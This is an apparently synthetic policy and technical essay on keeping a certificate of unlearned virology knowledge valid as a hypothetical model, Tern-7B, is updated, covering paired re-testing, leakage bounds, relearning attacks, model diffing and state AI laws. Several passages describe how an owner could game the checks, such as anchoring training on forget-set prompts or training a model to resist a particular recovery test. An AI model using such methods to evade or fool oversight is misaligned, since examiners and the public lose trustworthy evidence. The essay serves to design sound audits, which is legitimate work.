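The FDA will also consider plans for devices whose software updates automatically as it learns. I would exclude such updates from a removal plan. If Tern-7B learned from each day's conversations, its weights would change daily and need a new recovery test each time. Even with 4,000 questions per test, a year of independent daily tests would have about a 60% chance of wrongly failing a model that stayed at 28%. Collecting the conversations and fine-tuning once a quarter would require only four tests a year.

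## Re-testing only what an update could have affected

Tern-7B's draft plan repeats the whole virology exam and the recovery test after every fine-tune. Differential re-testing is an attempt to do less. The examiner runs the certified version and the new one on the same inputs, looks at where their answers differ, and repeats only the tests whose results the update could have changed. It has five steps:

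1. The examiner fixes the baseline, which consists of the certified file, the questions, the certified checkpoint's answers and the software that ran it.
2. The owner describes the change, ideally before making it, in an impact analysis like the one Common Criteria requires.
3. Both versions answer the same inputs on the same machine. The examiner also runs the certified version twice to learn how often an unchanged model's answers change.
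4. The examiner chooses which tests to repeat. A new system prompt can't affect a recovery test on the weights, for example, but a fine-tune can.
5. The examiner checks the new results against limits set in advance and decides.

The third step needs the old model. If the owner has deleted the certified weights, the examiner has only the recorded answers and can't ask the old version new questions or run new recovery tests on it. The certificate should therefore require the owner to keep the weights.

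### What pairing gains

The WMDP benchmark has 1,273 biology questions. Suppose an unlearned model scores 27% on them, about the same as Dang and colleagues' model did. If the examiner treats the old and new scores as two independent measurements, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.27 \times 0.73}{1273}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a measured rise must be at least about 2.9 points to count as significant. The test would miss a true rise of that size half the time.

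A paired comparison looks at each question separately. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference. If $d$ is the share of questions whose mark changes, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, which gives:

| Questions whose mark changes | Smallest significant rise, in points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 39% (two unrelated sets of guesses) | 2.9 |

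For example, an update might change the marks on 64 questions, 40 from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. The score would rise by only 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance by comparing two independent runs. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, 40 or more of the 64 would go from wrong to right only about 3% of the time.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same idea to reduce marking. If two versions disagree on 1% of inputs, their accuracy can't differ by more than 1 percentage point, whatever the right answers are. The method approves an update without any marking when the disagreement rate is below the tolerance, and otherwise marks only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed audits, 56% of harmless updates needed no marking. When marking was needed, the median was 327 answers, compared with 2,906 for an audit that marked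 inputs at random.

Re-marking only the answers that changed would save little on a multiple-choice exam, because the examiner already has the answer key. Written answers take more work to mark, but two written answers are rarely identical, and Balachandran's guarantees don't cover open-ended text that a judge has to grade.

### Declaring where an update will act

A useful update changes some answers on purpose, so a tight limit on all disagreement between the old and new models would reject it. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose limiting disagreement only on inputs that the update isn't meant to affect. Before training, the developer defines which inputs it should affect. This definition, called a declared change envelope, can be a rule, a description that a fixed judge model applies, or a score with a threshold. The developer publishes a hash of the definition,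 so nobody can later change it to match whatever the update did.

For a region $E$, the leakage is the share of decisions that change outside it:

$$\lambda(E) = \Pr\left[d_{\text{old}}(x) \ne d_{\text{new}}(x) \mid x \notin E\right]$$

A decision $d(x)$ can be the option letter that a model gives the highest probability. Because leakage compares two models, measuring it requires no answer key. A region that covered everything would have no leakage, so the developer must also report what share of traffic the region covers.

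One of their updates shows why a global limit doesn't work. The update's region covered 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there. These intended changes alone were 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total change would have rejected the update even if it had changed nothing outside its region.

Batching changes some of a model's decisions even without an update. Usama and Qadir call the rate of such changes the self-disagreement floor, and no certificate can set a limit below it. They measure the floor by running the old model again with a different batch size. It was 0.71% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama-3.1-8B, also an open model.

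Nearly all these changes affected questions where two options were almost tied. If a disturbance moves each option's score by at most $\delta$, the gap between the top two options can shrink by at most $2\delta$, so decisions with a gap larger than $2\delta$ stay the same.

This is a problem for comparisons on a forget set. A model that knows no virology should give the four options similar probabilities, so its answers are easier to flip than most. In Usama and Qadir's medical and legal fine-tunes, 50–60% of nearly tied decisions outside the declared region changed. If half of an unlearned model's virology answers changed, and the new answers fell evenly on the other options, about a quarter of the answers would switch between right and wrong. Pairing the results by question would then lower the smallest significant rise on 1,273 questions from 2.9 to only about 2.3 points.

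### How many inputs the comparison needs

Suppose the examiner compares $n$ inputs outside the declared region and finds no changed decision. The leakage is below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\alpha$ if

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \alpha$$

For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, this takes 59 inputs. The calculation is valid only if the examiner fixes the number of inputs beforehand and checks the results once. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recomputed a standard bound after every five inputs and stopped as soon as it passed. When the true leakage was exactly 2%, this procedure wrongly certified 33% of updates as below 2%, instead of the nominal 5%.

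Their sequential bound stays valid however often the examiner looks. After $t$ inputs with $S$ changed decisions, it computes for every possible leakage rate $p$

$$M_t(p) = \frac{B(1+S,\; 1+t-S)}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The numerator is the likelihood of the observed sequence averaged over all leakage rates, and the denominator is its likelihood if the rate is $p$. The bound excludes every $p$ for which the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$. With no changed decisions, this reduces to

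$$(t+1)(1-\varepsilon)^t \le \alpha$$

and a 5% limit takes 158 inputs. The factor $t+1$ is the cost of letting one audit certify any limit. If the developer commits to a single limit in advance, a one-sided sequential test needs far fewer:

| Limit on leakage, at 95% confidence | Fixed test | Sequential bound | One-sided sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 158 | 68 |
| 2% | 149 | 451 | 172 |

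These numbers assume that no decision changes during the audit, which is optimistic. At Qwen's floor of 0.71%, even an unchanged model has about a 34% chance of at least one changed decision in 59 inputs. To allow for one changed decision, the fixed test needs 93 inputs in total, and the examiner has to choose that number at the start. In simulations of an update that leaks 1% against a 2% limit, the sequential bound needed a median of 2,340 inputs and the one-sided test needed 1,070.

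The inputs must also be independent of the update. If the owner trains several candidates and uses the audit to pick the best one, the wrong model could pass because of an unlucky sample. Usama and Qadir had four candidates for each update, so for the sequential bound they allowed each candidate a quarter of the 5% error rate.

### Where real updates acted

Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. Their updates included fine-tuning on 2,000 medical questions, fine-tuning on 2,000 legal questions, and a company policy of filing science and technology news under business. The table gives the first run of each, in per cent:

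| Model and update | Changed decisions that were in scope | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 33.5 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | 24.0 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, policy | 9.7 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 25.2 | 15.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 22.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, policy | 7.6 | 30.5 | 2.7 |

Across all runs, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by these medical, legal and policy updates were in scope. Outside the declared region, the medical and legal updates switched 7–13% of decisions between right and wrong, but accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points.

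The policy update leaked into decisions outside news classification because the model had partly learned a rule about option letters. In the training questions, science was always option D and business always option C, and 82–84% of the decisions that changed outside news classification moved to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. A developer could easily have missed this problem and, in good faith, written an impact analysis that wrongly described the update as "news filing only".

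The amount of leakage followed the KL divergence between the old and new models' answer probabilities on inputs outside the region. Over 256 trained variants, the rank correlation was 0.94. There is a mathematical reason for part of this. If the old model's top two options differ in probability by $g$, a new model can reverse their order only if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{new}}) \ge \frac{g^2}{2}$$

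If the gap is 0.4, the divergence must be at least 0.08. A developer can calculate this condition before the audit. Of 99 variants whose predicted maximum leakage was below 10%, 93 leaked less than 5%.

Anchoring, which produced the last column of the table, adds this divergence to the training loss. The developer collects ordinary prompts in the format users will send and penalises the new model for departing from the old model's answer probabilities. None of the six medical, legal and policy updates could be certified at 5% leakage when trained with plain LoRA, but all six could with anchoring. Certification took between 200 and 1,750 inputs, and some updates needed a stronger penalty than the one in the table. After retraining with new random seeds, all six passed again on 11,951 questions that Usama and Qadir had held back.

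Anchoring also worked with full fine-tuning at a small learning rate, with one kind of reinforcement learning, and on Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It didn't work reliably on Mistral-7B, and it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's already small medical gain.

Leakage can accumulate over successive updates. After four plain updates, 19.0% of decisions outside all the declared regions had changed on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. Adding the bounds for the four anchored updates gave upper limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the last model directly with the first gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. This is another reason to compare every new version with the certified checkpoint.

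### Averages and open-ended answers

A low average can hide a complete change in one small subject. One of Usama and Qadir's updates inserted 400 false facts. With anchoring, it changed only 5.3% of out-of-scope decisions on Qwen, but it changed about nine in ten answers to questions about closely related facts that it should have left alone. If virology made up 1% of the traffic in Tern-7B's audit, an update could change every virology answer and add only 1 point to the leakage.

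The forget set therefore needs its own comparison and limit. A 5-point limit would be too loose because it would let Tern-7B's score rise from 26% to 31%, above the certificate's 30% maximum.

Comparing whole chat responses doesn't work yet. On 2,000 open-ended prompts, running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. Small numerical differences grow as a response gets longer, since each word depends on the words before it. The anchored updates changed between 23% and 40% of responses, and none could be certified even at 10% leakage. Another language model judged whether the substance had changed, and Usama and Qadir did not check its error rate against human judgements.

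Written answers to multiple-choice questions are much more stable, with a floor of 0.2–0.5%. Anchored updates changed 1.6–3.4% of answers. For Tern-7B's chat service, the examiner could ask factual virology questions and compare only whether each response contains the correct fact. This reduces each long response to a yes-or-no result, although the examiner would still have to measure the floor for this comparison.

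### Stable answers can hide easier recovery

The main objection to differential re-testing is that it compares answers, while the certificate also depends on how hard the knowledge is to bring back. The earlier fine-tuning experiments showed that models with equally poor answers can differ greatly in how hard the knowledge is to recover.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show how large the difference can be. They unlearned all the questions in a forget set, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the two groups to share as little information as possible, so a rise on the second group mostly reflects knowledge that was still in the model. These are some of their results for cybersecurity questions on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 57.6% before unlearning:

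| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. CIR and MCU are additions that steer unlearning away from the directions in which the model's internal states vary most. The four scores are within 3 points of one another before the recovery test and up to 24 points apart afterwards.

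Xiao and colleagues explain this by where in the internal states the unlearning acts. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the states along direction $k$. In a simplified model of training, the share of the unlearning that $T$ steps of fine-tuning reverse in that direction is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

for some constant $c$. If fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Most unlearning methods change mainly the high-variance directions, so their effect is easy to undo. A comparison of answers doesn't reveal which directions are holding the knowledge back.

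These experiments compare different unlearning methods, whereas a certifier needs to compare one model before and after an update. No published study appears to measure how often a routine update makes the removed knowledge easier to recover while leaving forget-set answers unchanged. Such an update is quite possible, since it could undo part of the suppression but not enough to change the most probable answer.

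Anchoring makes the problem worse. An owner could include virology questions among the anchor prompts, and training would keep the model's answers to them poor even as its weights changed. The model would pass the comparison because the owner had trained it to. The examiner should forbid anchoring on forget-set material, or at least require the owner to disclose it.

Any update to the weights therefore needs a new recovery test, even if the model's answers are stable. The examiner can pair this test as well by fine-tuning both versions on the same texts in the same order and comparing the results question by question. Fine-tuning results vary randomly, so the examiner should also repeat the fine-tuning on the certified checkpoint with several random seeds to measure how much the results differ without an update.

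The 80/20 split would suit Tern-7B, but it would leave only 200 of its 1,000 questions for testing, and a score of 28% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points. The examiner could instead run five fine-tunes, holding back a different fifth of the questions each time, so that every question is tested once.

### Cheap predictors of recovery

A measurement that predicted the recovery test's result could save most of this work. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose one based on how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. For a set of texts $C$ and weight $\theta_i$, the sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the loss $L$:

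$$F_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They calculated the relative change in these sensitivities between the original and unlearned models for three kinds of text: the material to forget, related material to keep, and general text. This requires no fine-tuning. They then ran a recovery attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions whose sensitivities had changed more on the material to forget tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

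The correlation isn't strong enough to replace a recovery test. Three of the 11 versions had hardly unlearned anything, so they had almost nothing to recover. Another three failed to recover because they had lost so much general ability. The correlation partly reflects these easy cases, and only five versions remain without them. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large shift doesn't certify durable removal. The general-text measurement may be more useful to an examiner, because a large change there is a sign that a model may resist recovery only because unlearning has broken it.

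The alignment gap from Chen, Hsieh and colleagues correlates more strongly with recovery, but both groups tested their predictors only on freshly unlearned models. Differential re-testing would need a predictor that detects when a later fine-tune has made recovery easier, and neither group tested for this. For now, an examiner could use the predictors to decide which of several candidate updates to test first, or to justify a longer recovery test, but not to skip a test.

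### Model diffing

Model diffing looks for differences inside two versions of a model instead of in their answers. Most current methods build on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activations down into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares two designs. A crosscoder takes the activations of both versions side by side and learns one shared set of features. The alternative, Diff-SAE, works on the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations,

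$$\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\Delta a + b)$$

and learns features $f$ from which it can reconstruct $\Delta a$. Anything the two versions have in common cancels out before the analysis begins.

For Tern-7B, the examiner would run virology texts through both the certified checkpoint and the new version and look for features that had become stronger. A feature that responded to viral proteins and was active only in the new version would be a good reason to write more questions on that subject.

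Finding no difference would mean much less than finding one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoder training isn't sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes within one architecture, and proposes a version designed for them. A short clinic fine-tune is this kind of change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to models of different designs, states that it aims to discover which features differ, not to measure by how much, but a certificate with a 30% limit needs a measurement. Suppressed knowledge may also produce little activity on the test texts, in which case there would be no feature to find until someone had restored the knowledge.

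### A clinic fine-tune of Tern-7B

Suppose Tern-7B's owner plans to fine-tune it for 100 steps on clinic conversations. The owner declares that region in advance and publishes its hash. After training, the examiner runs both versions on 2,000 general questions outside the region, and 30 decisions (1.5%) change. The sequential bound puts the leakage below 5%, so the examiner accepts the earlier results on general ability without repeating those tests.

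Virology is also outside the declared region, but the examiner still runs the full 4,000-question exam on it because an average over general traffic could hide a change there. The updated model scores 26.4%, compared with 26.0% for the certified checkpoint, and a paired test finds no significant rise.

The examiner then fine-tunes both versions on the same virology texts. The certified checkpoint reaches 28%, as it did originally, and the new version reaches 33%. The update exceeds the 30% limit even though its virology answers had looked stable, so the owner can't release it under the plan.

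Differential re-testing saved the examiner only the general tests here. It would save more after a change that left the weights alone.

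## Which changes should void, suspend or leave the certificate

A certifier can't repeat every test after every change, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes matter. The rule has to rest on something that someone can measure, and there are six main candidates:

| Measure | What it misses | What it flags needlessly | Who can measure it | How an owner could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any changed byte in the weight file | Adapters, search tools and anything else outside the file | The same weights saved in another file format | Anyone with the file, or a customer of a host that attests to its weights | Leave the file alone and load an adapter beside it |
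| Training compute | Short fine-tunes, merges and rounding | Long training that restores nothing | The owner, from its training logs | Split one run into several |
| Distance between old and new weights | Small shifts in the direction that restores the knowledge | Large shifts in other directions | Anyone with both files | Penalise distance during training |
| Content of the new data | Harmless text that restores the knowledge anyway | Medical text that restores nothing | The owner, or an examiner who gets the data | Hand over an incomplete dataset |
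| Change in answers | Knowledge that has become easier to recover | New wording, and near-ties that flip | Anyone who can question both versions | Train the model to keep its old answers |
| Repeated recovery test | Recovery methods the tester didn't try | Occasional chance failures | Anyone who can fine-tune a copy | Train the model to resist that particular test |

A changed-byte rule catches every new weight file and takes almost no effort to apply. The certifier can remove the rule's main source of false alarms by hashing the weights in a fixed order rather than hashing the file itself. But a new hash doesn't show whether any knowledge has returned. The recovery test measures that, though it takes longer and needs access to the weights.

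If a quicker check decided which updates get a recovery test, any harmful update it missed would escape the test too. Suppose a search of the training data for virology sends 80% of harmful updates to a recovery test that catches 95% of them. Together they catch 76%, and the other 24% of harmful updates leave the certificate in place. That might be acceptable if recovery tests took months, but short ones are quick.

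For changes to the weights, the best rule is therefore to run the recovery test whenever the hash changes and base the certificate's status on the result. The other measures can help the examiner choose which extra tests to run. The host can also hash its system prompt, tool list and filter rules, so that any edit to them triggers a check. This doesn't work for open web search, because the pages change without any edit by the host.

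### How frontier-AI rules decide that an update matters

Four recent sets of rules for the largest AI models also address when an update matters, but none covers removed knowledge.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) has the most detailed trigger. The EU's AI Office published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to meet the AI Act duties that have applied since August 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). A company that signs the safety chapter must write a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined".

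The examples include "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". They also include serious incidents, new uses of the model, and better evaluation methods that suggest the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The last can apply to a model that hasn't changed.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. It must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it internally, but can delay this by up to 15 business days if it provides an interim report. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

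Like the Common Criteria rules, the Code's trigger depends on whether the evidence still holds, which suits a removal certificate. But the company makes that judgement itself, and if it never repeats the recovery test, it may never have reasonable grounds to believe that anything is wrong.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish their criteria.

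The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same phrase and also leaves it undefined. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties give developers some reason to follow their published criteria, but also a reason to keep those criteria vague.

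New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or there is "a material change to the information reported". A certificate could likewise expire on a fixed date, or sooner if specified changes occur.

Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

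These audits happen once a year, so an update released just after one could go unaudited for almost a year. They also check whether the developer has complied with the law, which may not involve testing the model. But their independence rules would suit a removal certificate. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

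All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 1,200 times Tern-7B's total. Fine-tuning counts towards this threshold, which determines which models the laws cover but not which updates matter. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, so the return of knowledge from published virology papers might not count even in a much larger model.

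### A proposed schedule

The schedule below is an original proposal that no regulator or certifier has adopted. Each outcome applies to the changed version, and the certified checkpoint keeps its certificate unless noted otherwise. "The exam" means the set of virology questions.

| Change | Default outcome | Evidence that would alter it | Who must notify | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, merging or adding an adapter | Suspend both claims | Passing the exam and recovery test restores them; failing voids them | Owner | Before release |
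| Quantized, pruned or re-encoded file | Carry over if the certificate lists its hash; otherwise suspend both claims | Passing the same tests adds it to the list; recovered knowledge also voids the original's certificate | Host | Before serving it |
| New inference software or chips | Carry over for five business days, then suspend the system claim | A repeated exam on the new setup | Host | Within 72 hours |
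| Sampling settings | Carry over within the tested range; otherwise suspend the system claim | An exam at the new setting, with many samples per question | Host | Before the change |
| System-prompt edit | Suspend the system claim unless the new prompt has already passed the exam | Passing the exam; added virology facts require a full system test | Host | Before release |
| New retrieval, search, memory or other tool | Suspend the system claim | A system test with the tool connected | Host | Before release |
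| Filter removed or loosened, or router changed | Suspend the system claim | A system test in the new configuration | Host | Before release |
| Distilled student | No certificate | A separate assessment, with records of the teacher and starting weights | Student's developer | Before advertising it as certified |
| Third-party derivative | No certificate | A separate assessment; signs of hidden knowledge reopen the original's certificate | Modifier or host | Before advertising it as certified |
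| Accumulated small changes | Suspend both claims at a preset total | A full assessment, which sets a new baseline | Owner | Before the release that would exceed the total |
| Expiry | Void after 12 months, or 6 for a system claim that includes open web search | Passing all current tests | Examiner | 60 days before |
| New recovery method, model unchanged | Suspend the weights claim, and the system claim if the method works through the service | A re-test with the new method restores or voids the claim | Examiner | Within five business days of confirming that it works |
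| Unreported change | Void the affected claims | Suspend instead if the owner reports an accidental fault within 72 hours of finding it | Examiner | Within five business days of confirming it |

**Training** suspends the certificate because only a recovery test reliably shows whether the removal survived. The owner can run the test before release, so users needn't lose a certified service. The exception is a short, harmless fine-tune of a model that withstood much longer training on hazardous text.

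**Converted files** need only one test each, and recovered knowledge also counts against the original weights.

**Software and chips** get a grace period because they are unlikely to restore knowledge and a host shouldn't delay a security fix.

The certificate stays valid when **sampling settings** change within the permitted range, because the examiner has already tested that range. After **prompt edits**, the examiner must repeat the exam because new wording may bring out suppressed knowledge. The examiner can run it automatically on a private copy of the service, so the host never sees the questions.

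Changing the system's search or other tools, its filter, or its router suspends the system claim. The tools can supply the removed knowledge, and the earlier result may have depended on the filter or router.

**Distilled students** and **third-party derivatives** are new models that the examiner hasn't tested, so there is no certificate to suspend.

Small changes need a preset limit on their combined total, such as the 500 training steps in Tern-7B's plan, because each one may be too small to notice. An expiry date forces the owner to pass newer tests even if nobody has reported a problem. The six-month limit for services with web search is a matter of judgement.

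A **new recovery method** suspends the certificate because the claim may have been false from the start. The examiner shouldn't void it immediately, since a method that works on one model may fail on another.

**Unreported changes** need a heavier penalty than reported ones, or owners would gain by hiding them. Suppose reporting a change leads to a three-day suspension, and the examiner detects half of all hidden changes. If detection also led to a three-day suspension, owners would lose an average of 1.5 days per hidden change. If it led to a new six-week assessment, they would lose an average of 21 days.

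### One year of updates to Tern-7B

Suppose Tern-7B is certified for both claims on 1 January. The dates and scores below are invented. The limits, below 28% on the exam and below 30% on the recovery test, come from its draft plan.

| Date | Change | Test result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Default temperature rises from 0.7 to 0.9, within the tested range | None needed | Both claims carry over |
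| 2 March | Friendlier system prompt | Exam 26.5%, before release | System claim carries over |
| 6 April | First clinic fine-tune, 100 steps | Exam 26.3%, recovery test 28.9%, before release | Both claims cover the new version |
| 19 May | Security patch to the inference software | Exam 26.4%, three days later | Both claims carry over |
| 22 June | Second clinic fine-tune, 100 more steps | Exam 26.4%, recovery test 33% | The owner can't release it |
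| 3 August | Web search | Exam 72% | System claim suspended until 12 August |
| 12 October | Researchers publish a new recovery method | Recovery test 41% | Weights claim suspended, then void on 26 October |
| 7 December | Newly unlearned version | Passes the full assessment | New certificate |

June's failure doesn't affect the version already in use, which passed its tests in April. But the examiner should put a comparison model that never had the knowledge through the same clinic fine-tunes and recovery test. If the comparison model reached 32%, most of the rise would come from ordinary learning. If it reached only 29%, the examiner should reopen the existing certificate, because harmless training would have made hidden knowledge easier to recover. Suppose it reached 32%. Under the plan, the owner still can't make further fine-tunes until the examiner has found the cause.

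In August, the owner launches web search before testing it. After the exam, the owner limits the tool to a collection of clinical guidelines. The score falls to 27.2%, and the examiner restores the system claim after nine days.

In October, the examiner applies the new method to the certified checkpoint and April's version, because they share a removal. Both reach 41%, compared with 29% for the comparison model, so the weights claim fails for both. The method requires fine-tuning, which users of the chat service can't do. The examiner repeats the exam through the service, gets 26.5% and leaves the system claim in place.

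Over the year, the system claim is in force for 356 days and the weights claim for 309.

### Would strict rules void every certificate within weeks?

Under a strict rule that voided both claims after any change to the model or service, Tern-7B would lose them on 10 February, after 40 days, because of a new temperature setting. If a new assessment took six weeks and every further change restarted it, then with the same events both claims would be in force for only 119 days of the year. The owner could avoid some of the gaps by releasing changes together, but this would delay the security patch.

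The proposed schedule does much better because most tests take place before release, while the old version is still in service. Its longest gap comes from a failed removal, in which case the certificate should lapse.

The schedule could still be hard on small owners. They might not be able to afford a private copy of the service or repeated expert-written exams, and they would have to wait whenever the examiner was busy. Many current unlearning methods also fail short recovery tests, so many models wouldn't qualify even if the rules on updates were looser.

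### Would lenient rules make certificates misleading?

The proposed schedule allows some changes without a new recovery test, so a certificate could remain in force after one of them has made the knowledge accessible. The greatest risk is probably a software fault during the five-day grace period. A certifier that finds this risk unacceptable could limit the grace period to security fixes.

If accredited laboratories can lift suspensions themselves, some may be too lenient with the owners who pay them. If the certifier repeats a random one in five of their tests, it has a 74% chance of checking at least one of six updates that a laboratory wrongly passed. The Illinois rules on auditors' fees and financial interests would also help.

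Users also need to see when a claim has lapsed. The certifier should keep a public register that shows, for every listed hash and service, whether each claim is in force, suspended or void, and why. The host should display the same status in the product. A frontier developer that advertises a void biosecurity certificate might also break California's law, which prohibits such developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. No court appears to have considered such a case.

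No schedule can protect users from a recovery method that its discoverers keep secret. The certificate should therefore state what the examiner tested and found, for example that "500 training steps on these texts did not raise the score to 30%". A label such as "virology-free" would be misleading even on the day of issue.
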